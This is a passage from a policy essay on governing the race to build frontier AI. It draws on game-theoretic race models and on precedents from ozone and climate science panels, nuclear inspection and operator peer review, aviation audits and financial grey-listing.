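Telling companies more about each other can backfire, though a body might want to do it if companies respond to what their rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

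Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, because it probably can't win otherwise. When all capabilities are public, close races are the dangerous ones, because a leader with a rival just behind will cut its precautions to stay in front. A leader that is far ahead can take full precautions and still win. The danger is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Secrecy is safer than openness in some races, but in the second row, where enmity is lower and skipping precautions helps a team more, openness is safer.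 Adding teams usually increases the danger.

Complete ignorance is hardly possible in 2026, because companies publish their models' test scores. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was a fair description of 2013, when nobody knew how hard it would be to build powerful AI. A body today therefore has to choose between the other two columns, and later research is more favorable to openness. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), revealing capabilities publicly reduces risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and a team can almost guarantee victory by skimping on safety.

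In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams choose once and cannot respond to what they learn. Secrecy does more harm when firms can respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before releasing them. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival notices, and makes it harder to keep both firms pacing. An inspector who could see unreleased models would shorten that delay.

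Being able to detect whether a rival has stopped can discourage a company from stopping first. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms can't restart once they have stopped, and each suspects that the other is reckless and will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that if trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes. At an intermediate level of trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both possible. Faster detection can at first make stopping less stable, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Once detection is fast enough, stopping becomes stable again.

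An international body should avoid publishing a ranking of who is ahead when the companies have no agreement, because its main effect is to show the leader how close its rival is. If the companies have agreed to a limit, the same data can show that one of them is breaking it.

### Rewards, penalties and pledges

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards with penalties. In its model, developers compete for a large prize. Safe development costs more and is slower than unsafe development, but an unsafe developer risks a disaster that destroys its winnings. Developers tend to copy whoever earns more rather than calculate their best response.

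When unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. Above 78%, developers become safe without outside help. Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off if all were safe, but they copy one another and end up developing unsafely. Below 33%, speed is worth the risk even for the group as a whole.

A safe developer can penalise an unsafe one by slowing it down, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share knowledge. It can reward a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer taking it. When the risk is in the middle range, penalties usually reduce unsafe development more than rewards do. When the risk is low, strong penalties, unlike rewards, can stop developers from taking risks that benefit the group. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards while the risk is unknown, and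 penalties once there is good evidence that it is high. A scientific panel could help by telling governments which range the risk is in.

The model is seriously limited, however, because it assumes that only the risk-taker loses from a disaster, whereas both companies lose in the worked example. It also ignores losses to the public, so a risk that looks worthwhile for the group may be bad for everybody else.

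*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes a race in which two developers can also promise each other beforehand to be safe. The promise counts only if both make it, and a developer that breaks it faces a penalty from the other developer or an outside institution. A developer that refuses to promise may take risks without penalty. In a short race, this arrangement led to good results for the group in every range of risk, because the penalties fell only on developers that broke the promise.

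Suppose companies A and B in the worked example both sign such a pledge, and the penalty for breaking it is 2. At L = 10, going fast is worth 3 more than being careful, so both break the pledge and accept the penalty. At L = 30, going fast is worth only 1 more, so the panel's report has made the penalty large enough for both to keep the pledge. Frontier companies' voluntary commitments to governments carry no legal penalty, so the good results in this model do not apply to them.

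Someone also has to impose the penalties. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts note in their research agenda, *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, that an institution needs a budget for this but can observe more of the field than any one company. Research on other cooperation problems suggests that the institution should first reward those who cooperate, then switch to penalizing those who don't once enough participants cooperate. The same research found that local institutions worked better than a global one in games about climate change, which is a point against a single worldwide agency for AI.

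### More companies, and governments

Most of these models have two players, but real races have more. In the assurance game, a company needs to be more than 50% sure that its rival will be careful. If it has five rivals, each independently 85% likely to be careful, the chance that all five will be careful is only 44%. One fast company may take the market, so a body would have to vouch for all of them, including any in countries that refuse to let it inspect.

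Real companies also have more than two choices. They can be somewhat careful, or neglect safety without meaning to. Askell and colleagues warn that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company is keeping an agreement. Safety-minded engineers can also give a company less reason to go fast by threatening to leave if it does.

A government can strengthen a company's incentive to race by subsidising it or protecting it from liability, because the government wants its own company to win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the race as a game between states, each of which can either pause completely or race and accept a 15% risk of catastrophe. It argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. If it did, companies would have to follow the law, and an international body would need to persuade far fewer people.

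### Changing what developers want

Penalties and demanding buyers change what a company earns but not its aims. Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, calls such measures extrinsic. They use constraints or incentives to get AI developers to choose beneficial designs even if they don't want to. Intrinsic measures make developers want beneficial designs. Examples are building social norms among AI researchers, choosing messengers they respect, presenting beneficial AI more appealingly, and stigmatizing AI that is not beneficial.

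Baum argued that intrinsic measures matter at least as much as the extrinsic ones that earlier research had concentrated on. Extrinsic measures generally need someone to check compliance and punish offenders, and their success can depend on how people feel about them. Most dog owners obey laws that require them to clean up after their dogs, even though the authorities rarely enforce them. But a ban on burning the American flag might lead to more flag burning in protest. Baum relied on examples like these from other fields because little research existed on promoting beneficial AI. They make it plausible that developers' attitudes matter, but can't show how much.

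In the worked example, even a modest change in attitude would be enough to make a company careful. Suppose an accident would also cost the public 100. At L = 30, a company that counted more than a tenth of the public's loss as its own would act as if L were above 40, and would be careful whatever its rival did. At L = 10, it would have to count more than three tenths. By raising L, the panel's evidence therefore also makes intrinsic measures easier.

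But a body may change the aims of only one of the two companies. In the prisoner's dilemma at L = 30, the convinced company would be careful and expect to lose 2, while its unconvinced rival would go fast and expect to earn 6. Over several years, the rival could use that money to buy more chips and hire more researchers, and the company that cares less would end up doing most of the development. With the demanding buyers, convincing one company could be enough. The rival earns 5 by matching a careful company and 4 by going fast, so it would be careful too if it could see that the other company really was.

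Engineers may respect an agency's AI researchers more than any other messengers, but convincing the engineers may not convince the managers who decide on a release. In that case, the engineers' views matter mainly if the managers fear losing staff. To the company, a wave of resignations is an ordinary business loss, so an intrinsic measure aimed at employees can act as an extrinsic one on their employer.

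The way a body talks about the race could also affect it. Askell and colleagues treat companies as purely profit-driven for most of their analysis, but they find this assumption implausible and warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. If a panel repeatedly told two companies that their rivals would never slow down, it could lower each company's estimate of the chance that the other will be careful from 60% to 40%. In the assurance game, that drop alone would make both go fast.

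## Scientific advice on ozone and climate, and how companies responded

Scientists told the chemical and oil industries that their products were causing global harm. Among the leading companies, DuPont agreed to stop making the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, while Exxon kept selling oil and publicly questioned the kind of forecasts its own scientists had made.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

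Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, nontoxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. Chlorine is a catalyst, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer reaches the ground.

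DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how DuPont's position changed over the next fourteen years. At first the company promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It helped pay for academic research and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results.

Some of DuPont's customers acted sooner. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and other consumer brands followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Federal agencies then proposed to phase out nonessential aerosol uses. American CFC factories were left with spare capacity, and CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, did not rise for more than a decade.

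In 1980, after a National Academy of Sciences report predicted that the world would lose 16% of its ozone, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to regulate other uses. DuPont helped organise a trade association to resist. Two further Academy reports then lowered the estimate to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

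British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. Researchers were still arguing about its cause in June 1986, when two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began working out how the industry's growing output would affect the ozone layer. Almost every scenario they tested showed significant losses. Senior managers accepted their conclusion that production should not rise further. In September, DuPont publicly supported international limits.

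A year later, on 16 September 1987, twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required production to fall by half by 2000. All 197 countries eligible to join had ratified it by 2012, and UNEP's *Achievements in Stratospheric Ozone Protection* (2012) calls it the first treaty to achieve universal ratification. (UNEP is the UN Environment Programme.)

DuPont supported the Protocol but still opposed a complete phase-out. Three US senators asked the company to stop making CFCs in February 1988, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, and its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused in early March. He wrote that the evidence did not point to "the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland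 was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended ending almost all CFC production, and senior managers agreed in less than a week.

DuPont announced the phase-out on 24 March. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* put the company's CFC sales at $600 million a year. DuPont gave no final date but hoped to have substitutes for refrigeration within five years.

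### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont said it had based its decision on science alone, and one of its executives told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. The timing gives this some support, because the state of the substitutes and the profits on CFCs cannot have changed much in the three weeks between Heckert's refusal and the announcement. The Senate approved the Protocol that month, but DuPont already supported it, so the main new fact was the panel's report.

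The senators' letter may also have had some effect. It reminded DuPont of its old promise, which was embarrassing for a company proud of its environmental reputation. DuPont officials said the letter had made no difference. But when they visited several senators to explain the new policy, they left out Robert Stafford, who had prompted the letter.

Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont made the important decision in 1986, when Steed and the director of the trade association believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating, so a treaty that halved production over more than a decade was a milder alternative. In 1988, DuPont's officials also knew that the panel's findings would soon lead governments to speed up the timetable. The company's head of external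 affairs argued that rivals would announce their own withdrawal if DuPont didn't, and he wanted DuPont to get the credit.

DuPont had also identified the leading alternative to CFCs in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. But manufacturers expected substitutes to cost five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, so few customers would switch while CFCs were still available. A treaty would create the market DuPont needed, and the company expected higher profit margins on substitutes because few rivals could make such complex chemicals.

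The treaty also applied to DuPont's foreign competitors. When the United States alone restricted aerosols in the 1970s, American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the global market. DuPont supported the Protocol only after US officials assured it that European producers would gain no advantage from its terms. The treaty therefore reduced what a rival could gain by continuing production while others cut back. That kind of gain was the main obstacle to caution in the earlier example of two racing companies.

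Substitutes and expected regulation best explain why DuPont was willing to give up CFCs, while the panel's evidence best explains when it moved and why it then accepted a complete phase-out rather than a 50% cut. These causes overlap because the evidence was also the reason to expect stricter rules. Maxwell and Briscoe relied partly on DuPont officials who volunteered their time, and who may have remembered their motives as more principled or more shrewd than they were.

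DuPont's later behaviour fits the commercial explanation. After committing itself to substitutes, it stopped stressing scientific uncertainty and in 1991 urged the EPA to speed up the phase-out. Some of those substitutes, called HCFCs, also damaged ozone, though less than CFCs did. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs, a DuPont spokesman told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could replace them, but Congress limited HCFCs anyway.

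### The expert panels inside the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol requires its member governments to reassess their controls at least every four years, after convening panels of experts. *Assessment Panels* records that governments approved four panels in 1989, covering science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and later merged the last two into the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. In London in 1990, governments replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries comply. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* reports that the world had phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances by 2010.

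The science panel can tell governments how much ozone the world is losing. The technology panel tells them whether users can manage without a chemical and how far the phase-out has progressed. If refrigerator makers claim that no substitute works in hot climates, governments can ask the technology panel to check.

UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* set the panel's size at about 18 to 22 people, roughly half of them from developing countries. Governments nominate the members and appoint them for up to four years at a time. Committees of about 20 people each do the detailed work. Members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from a government, company or campaign group. They decide by consensus, record minority views and do not recommend policy.

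Engineers and other specialists with commercial ties may serve on the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). UNEP's *TEAP Members* includes declarations from a British refrigeration consultant who advises trade associations and companies, and from a doctor who chairs a unit that tests new inhaled medicines. One of the panel's three co-chairs works for the EPA. In the podcast *Your Planet, Your Health*, Stephen Andersen credits the panel's success partly to engineers who worked on replacements for ozone-depleting substances, though he helped to run the panel and so is not a neutral judge.

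Members must declare their jobs, investments, patents and consultancies every year. A financial stake may count as a conflict of interest, but a strong opinion does not. Three quarters of the panel can vote to exclude a member from a subject. Members may keep commercial secrets, but anyone who does must stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. An AI panel could adopt the same rule for employees of frontier companies.

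### How the climate panel works

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also reviews evidence, but governments have more control over its conclusions. Its members are countries, 195 of them at present. They elect a bureau of scientists to manage the work. The procedures that the IPCC (2013) adopted take each report through these steps:

1. The bureau invites experts to a meeting that drafts an outline. Governments then decide whether to commission the report and what it will cover.
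2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The bureau chooses from these lists and may add other experts. It aims for a range of scientific views, a balance of men and women, and normally at least two authors from developing countries in each team.
3. The authors write a draft, mainly from peer-reviewed research. They must describe competing views that have significant scientific support.
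4. Outside experts review the first draft, usually for eight weeks.
5. Governments and experts review the second draft for at least eight weeks. Two to four review editors normally oversee the comments on each chapter.
6. The authors finish the report, and governments send written comments on its short summary for policymakers.
7. Government delegates meet and approve the summary line by line. They consult the lead authors to make sure that it still matches the full report.

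Governments then accept the full report without debating it line by line, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024). Acceptance means they consider the report comprehensive, objective and balanced. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can see which objections the authors rejected.

The summary must be "policy-relevant but policy-neutral". It can include an estimate of how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide would cause, but not a recommendation that a country tax carbon. This rule lets governments that disagree about taxes approve the same findings, but it also lets a company accept the whole summary without promising to do anything.

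The procedure takes a great deal of work. Hicks and Ward count 209 lead authors, 50 review editors and more than 600 contributing authors for one volume published in 2013. A full cycle of reports takes five to seven years, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that governments disagreed in late 2025 about the timetable for the next reports. Many wanted them in time for a 2028 review of the Paris Agreement, while others wanted longer to read them. They did not agree on a timetable and settled for a measure that let work continue in 2026.

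Companies have no vote in the IPCC, but governments can defend an industry's interests there. *Governmental Approval* describes how oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the term "fossil fuel" in report outlines. Critics have also accused the IPCC of making its forecasts too optimistic for the sake of political compromise. But a government that has approved a finding in public cannot easily dismiss it later. This approval doesn't determine whether a company believes the finding; Exxon had reached similar conclusions before the IPCC existed.

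### What Exxon knew

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) tested how accurate the company's forecasts had been. It drew on 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed papers that Exxon or ExxonMobil scientists had written or co-written. Twelve of these documents contained a total of 16 usable temperature forecasts. Exxon's scientists had built or run the models for 12 of the forecasts, mostly with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside research.

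Supran and colleagues then compared each forecast with the temperatures that scientists later measured. Ten of the 16 forecasts matched the measurements within the statistical margin of error. The count rose to 12 after they corrected for differences between actual emissions and those Exxon's scientists had assumed. On average, the forecasts predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as models from universities and governments.

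They also gave each forecast a skill score. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and a forecast no more accurate than assuming no warming scores zero. Forecasts from Exxon's own models averaged 72%. The forecasts that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored 38% to 66%, depending on the scenario.

Exxon's managers had seen some of this work. A 1982 briefing that circulated widely among them included a forecast with a skill score of 82%. Yet in 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that people lacked a "sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions". In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes of climate change. Earlier work by two of the same researchers found that Mobil and ExxonMobil promoted doubt in most of their public communications on the subject, while Exxon overwhelmingly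 accepted in its internal documents that people were causing global warming.

Two of the three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against ExxonMobil and other companies and supported campaigns to sell shares in fossil fuel companies. Other researchers can check their temperature comparison, because it uses public documents and established methods. It is harder to know what Raymond privately believed. The archive is also incomplete, since it contains only what the company, journalists and campaigners have released.

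Even so, the study is strong evidence that a company can have good information about a danger and not act on it. Exxon's scientists would have learned little from a more accurate IPCC report. To act on what it knew, Exxon would have had to shrink its main business, whereas DuPont could replace a minor product with a more profitable one. Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 that climate policy would lack the favourable conditions of the ozone case, because a few industries would bear most of the cost while the benefits were spread across the world.

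### Speed and the proposal for two AI assessments

An IPCC cycle is too slow for AI. Pouget and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued that no single report could be fast, scientifically rigorous and politically accepted at once. Involving more governments slows the work. Relying on peer-reviewed research makes a report more rigorous but leaves out the newest information, which companies hold. Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two separate assessments.

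The United Nations would lead the first report, on the model of the IPCC. Scientists and governments would write it together over several years, and it would cover the benefits of AI and a wide range of risks. Governments would then be more likely to use the findings as a basis for joint action, and officials who had worked on the text would already know one another when they needed to make a decision.

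The second report would appear at least once a year and cover only the risks of the most advanced AI. Independent academics would control the text, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions. This would let the academics discuss uncertain forecasts that governments might otherwise fight over. The report would continue the work of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which the British government commissioned in 2023 under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

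Pouget and colleagues considered three hosts for the annual report. The network of testing institutes had close contact with companies but few member countries. The OECD had experience with such reports, but China was unlikely to join as an equal partner. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, was more independent and inclusive but lacked secure funding. They thought a UN-led scientific report would be the most viable option if the world could manage only one assessment. The General Assembly created the UN Panel a year later.

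One risk of having two reports is that a company could quote whichever suited it if the annual report warned of a danger and the slower UN report played it down. Pouget and colleagues want the two groups to share advisers and hold joint events, but not to harmonise their findings, because the annual report could lose its independence. Keeping a report that governments cannot delay therefore means accepting some public disagreement.

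### Secrecy, substitutes and disagreement

Scientists could measure ozone loss without DuPont's permission, and they could estimate future damage because chemical companies reported their CFC production through a trade association. AI companies, by contrast, control access to their models, so an AI panel that reads only published research could miss what the companies know privately, as people studying Exxon could before journalists found its climate memos in 2015.

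Pouget and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries that would collect data from companies, remove names and commercial secrets, and pass on the rest. Testing institutes could do this. The arrangement would work only if companies handed over unfavourable results as well as favourable ones, so Pouget and colleagues mention reporting requirements and legal protection for companies that share data. Only governments could provide these.

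There is also no clear substitute for a powerful AI model. A refrigerator can run on a different chemical, but a model that finds flaws in software helps both defenders and attackers, and its developer can't remove the danger without losing some of the usefulness. The nearest equivalents are stronger safeguards, a more specialised model, or a release to selected users first. A panel like the ozone treaty's technology panel could report each year on which of these work and what they cost. Companies would then find it harder to claim that a safeguard was impractical, and large customers would know what to ask for.

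When experts disagree, companies have a reason to wait. DuPont abandoned its research on substitutes when the Academy lowered its estimates. AI experts disagree about what the dangers are and how large they are, and governments disagree about what to emphasize. Ireland's representative complained that the tone of the interim version of Bengio's report was "excessively negative".

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists agreed on what had caused the ozone hole, starting with a partial cut in CFCs that they could tighten later. When the evidence became stronger, they agreed within three years to a complete phase-out. In March 1988, DuPont's managers could see that a worrying report would lead to stricter limits. AI has no global treaty with limits to tighten, so a frontier AI company that reads an equally worrying report has much less reason to expect that its rivals will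 have to change too.

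## Nuclear, aviation and finance bodies: standards that gained force

International bodies in nuclear power, aviation and finance write standards that they mostly cannot enforce themselves. Operators and governments still follow many of these standards, usually because someone else can withhold something they need, such as insurance, permission to land or a foreign bank's business.

### The nuclear agency

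The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began in 1957 with a bargain. Countries with nuclear technology would help others use it for electricity, medicine and research. In return, recipients would promise not to use this help for weapons and let inspectors check. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 extended these checks, known as safeguards, to all the nuclear material of every country that joined, except the five recognised nuclear powers.

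Safeguards work rather like a financial audit. A country declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds and where. Inspectors compare its records with what they find, measure samples, and leave seals and cameras behind so nobody can move material unnoticed between visits. Hans Blix, who ran the agency in the 1980s and 1990s, compared this to inspecting a lift, since passengers would have less confidence in the lift if a sign said the building's owner had inspected it himself. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) retells his comparison and notes that the agency can refer violations to the UN Security Council. Referrals have sometimes ended in military action, but the process is slow and contentious.

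The audit covered only what a country declared. Iraq belonged to the treaty and admitted inspectors regularly while it secretly worked on enriching uranium, partly at a site they visited. The agency uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, which countries can choose whether to adopt. Those that do must declare more of their nuclear activities, including some that involve no uranium, and let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and take swabs for traces of enrichment. An AI inspectorate would be in the agency's pre-1991 position if it tested only the models a company chose to show.

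An international AI body would also find models harder to count than uranium. Uranium has mass and gives off radiation, and enriching it takes special equipment. Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them without moving the original, so finding the declared copy in place doesn't tell an inspector whether others exist. A model's danger is also hard to measure. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that small changes in a test's wording can change a model's score considerably, and that nobody can list every harmful use in advance. They quote Britain's testing institute, which wrote in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe.

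Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to uranium, since advanced chips are physical objects from a few suppliers. Most of the proposed agreements that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would regulate any model whose training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations, but the proposed thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold range. Better algorithms also let developers do more with less computing power, so some researchers want to revise the threshold every couple of months. The IAEA's threshold is steadier because it doesn't depend on software. It treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as about enough for a bomb.

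The agency has also benefited because the nuclear powers all want to stop other countries from getting the bomb, which makes it easier for them to agree on inspections. Trager and colleagues see less shared interest among the great powers in AI, where one country might use inspections to learn what a rival's best companies can do. Some states are believed to have learned technological secrets through the IAEA.

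### The nuclear operators' own associations

The American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that March. Operators around the world formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Both exist so that companies can learn from each other's mistakes, as INPO's Jeff Place explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

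INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, a report by the US nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO, which has 22 members. Their dues pay for most of its budget of about $110 million, their chief executives sit on its board, and they lend it engineers, usually for 18 to 24 months.

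Each plant receives a WANO peer review or an INPO site visit about every two years. The team studies the plant's data before arriving. It includes people who do the same jobs at other companies' plants, so a maintenance manager may have to explain a shortcut to another maintenance manager. The reviewers watch the staff at work and compare what they see with published standards, which cover 15 areas and often exceed legal requirements. At the end, the team briefs the company's chief executive in person, including on whether the staff put safety first. The company then gets a written report and an overall score, which has traditionally run from 1 (the best) to 4. INPO later checks that the company has fixed the problems.

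INPO doesn't publish the results because, it argues, plant staff would stop speaking frankly if outsiders could use their admissions against them. It also asks members to keep its documents out of lawsuits. So the pressure on a weak performer comes from a small group of people who know the business. The chief executive of a badly run plant meets the others at an annual conference, and they have good reason to care because an accident at one plant would hurt all of them. If he does nothing, INPO's chief executive raises the problem with him and then, if necessary, with his board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership.

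According to INPO, its evaluations also affect what members pay for insurance. Members that belong to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer, have told INPO to give the insurer copies of their evaluations. Federal rules require operators to insure their plants against accident damage, so a company can't avoid a higher premium by going without cover.

INPO is the closest precedent for an international body that persuades companies directly, but it works alongside a regulator, the NRC, that can fine an operator or shut its plant. If INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules and hasn't reported it, INPO makes sure that the NRC finds out. NRC staff can also watch INPO's evaluations if the company agrees. A chief executive who ignores INPO therefore risks action by the NRC as well as his colleagues' disapproval. Regulation was also a concern when the industry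 founded INPO, a decision influenced by the presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island. Companies had good reason at the time to expect stricter rules.

The regulator can't explain everything, though, because the NRC checks whether plants comply with the law, while INPO gets companies to go beyond it. American plants have improved a great deal since 1979. The median plant is now available to produce more than 93% of its possible output, and radiation doses and industrial accidents are near their lowest levels on record. But these figures come from INPO itself, and Place gives most of the credit to the companies' own staff. Nobody can say how much INPO, the NRC and the insurer each contributed, because all three worked on the same plants over the same years. My best guess is that INPO supplied the knowledge and the NRC made it unwise for companies to ignore it.

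Nuclear companies also had less to lose from cooperating than AI companies do. Utilities mostly served separate regions, though some now compete, and a plant that avoids breakdowns sells more electricity. Frontier AI companies compete for the same customers, and a safety test can delay a sale. Their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, does not list inspecting members among its tasks, and no insurer or regulator uses the Forum's findings to set prices or rules.

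WANO has shown that such reviews can cross political divides. INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre, one of four worldwide. The centre's members include two Chinese companies and operators from Canada, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. But increasingly complex American export controls have limited which documents INPO can share with WANO.

### Aviation audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, writes safety standards for air travel but does not license pilots or airlines. Its auditors examine governments, checking whether a country has adequate aviation laws and whether its officials can properly supervise airlines, airports and air traffic control. If they find a serious gap, ICAO records a "significant safety concern".

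Other countries impose the penalties for failing to meet ICAO standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether a country meets them, and can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States if it doesn't. China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum. An airline with well-maintained aircraft can therefore lose a route because its government supervises airlines badly, which gives it a reason to demand better supervision from that government.

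ICAO also helps countries improve. Trager and colleagues report that after a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. Kyrgyzstan resolved the safety concern the audit had raised.

### The finance task force and its grey list

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. Its recommendations are not legally binding. They tell governments, for example, to make banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments. In a mutual evaluation, experts from other countries examine a country's laws and judge whether those laws work in practice, using a list of 11 outcomes.

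FATF publishes the names of countries that do badly. Those that have agreed to fix their problems go on the grey list, which had 19 countries in February 2021. Those that won't cooperate go on the blacklist, which at that time contained only Iran and North Korea.

Grey-listing imposes no formal restrictions, but banks react to it. A bank in Senegal, one of the 19, relies on larger foreign banks to send and receive money abroad. Once Senegal is on the list, a foreign bank has to check these payments more carefully, and may decide the business is no longer worth the trouble.

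*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, estimated that a country's quarterly capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP when it joins the grey list. A country that produces $25 billion a quarter would receive about $1.9 billion less per quarter around the time of its listing.

Listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, so a simple comparison would overstate the effect of listing. Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 variables, built from figures such as interest rates, exchange rates and credit ratings. They used lasso, a machine learning method that drops variables which add little to a prediction. They ran it once to find the variables that best predicted capital inflows, and again to find those that best predicted grey-listing. Then they estimated the effect of listing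 with an ordinary regression that controlled for every variable selected in either run.

The result is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 10.5% of GDP. Only 28 of the 81 countries in the final sample had been on the list, and listings made up about 0.7% of the observations. The result also depends on the period chosen. The main estimate covers three quarters on each side of the announcement, while one quarter on each side gives 4.8% and four give 8.2%. Lasso also can't control for factors missing from the data. A corruption scandal, for instance, might both frighten investors and lead to a listing.

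Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found a much smaller fall, of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They tried to separate the effect of the listing from what banks had already done in anticipation of it, which may explain part of the difference. Some older studies found little or no effect. Grey-listing probably does reduce inflows, but estimates of how much differ severalfold.

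The harm falls mainly on emerging and developing economies. Lagarda and Verastegui also found that after a country leaves the list, inflows recover only 40% to 70% of the loss, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. Some banks over-comply by dropping customers in a risky country instead of checking each one, so honest exporters lose their accounts along with money launderers. Other research that Lagarda and Verastegui review links grey-listing to cuts in development aid and argues that it can trap poorer countries in superficial compliance, with burdensome reforms that change little.

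FATF has shown that publishing a list can make governments and banks act, but neither paper tests whether grey-listing reduces money laundering. A list of countries with weak AI oversight could likewise prompt action without improving oversight. A government might pass an AI law that it has no staff to enforce, while foreign companies stop serving its hospitals and universities as a precaution.

### Certifying countries for AI

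Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would combine features of ICAO, FATF and the UN's shipping agency. It would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country might have to license three things:

- the development and release of any model whose training uses more than about 10²⁴ operations
- companies that train models with large amounts of computing power
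- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not serve unlicensed companies

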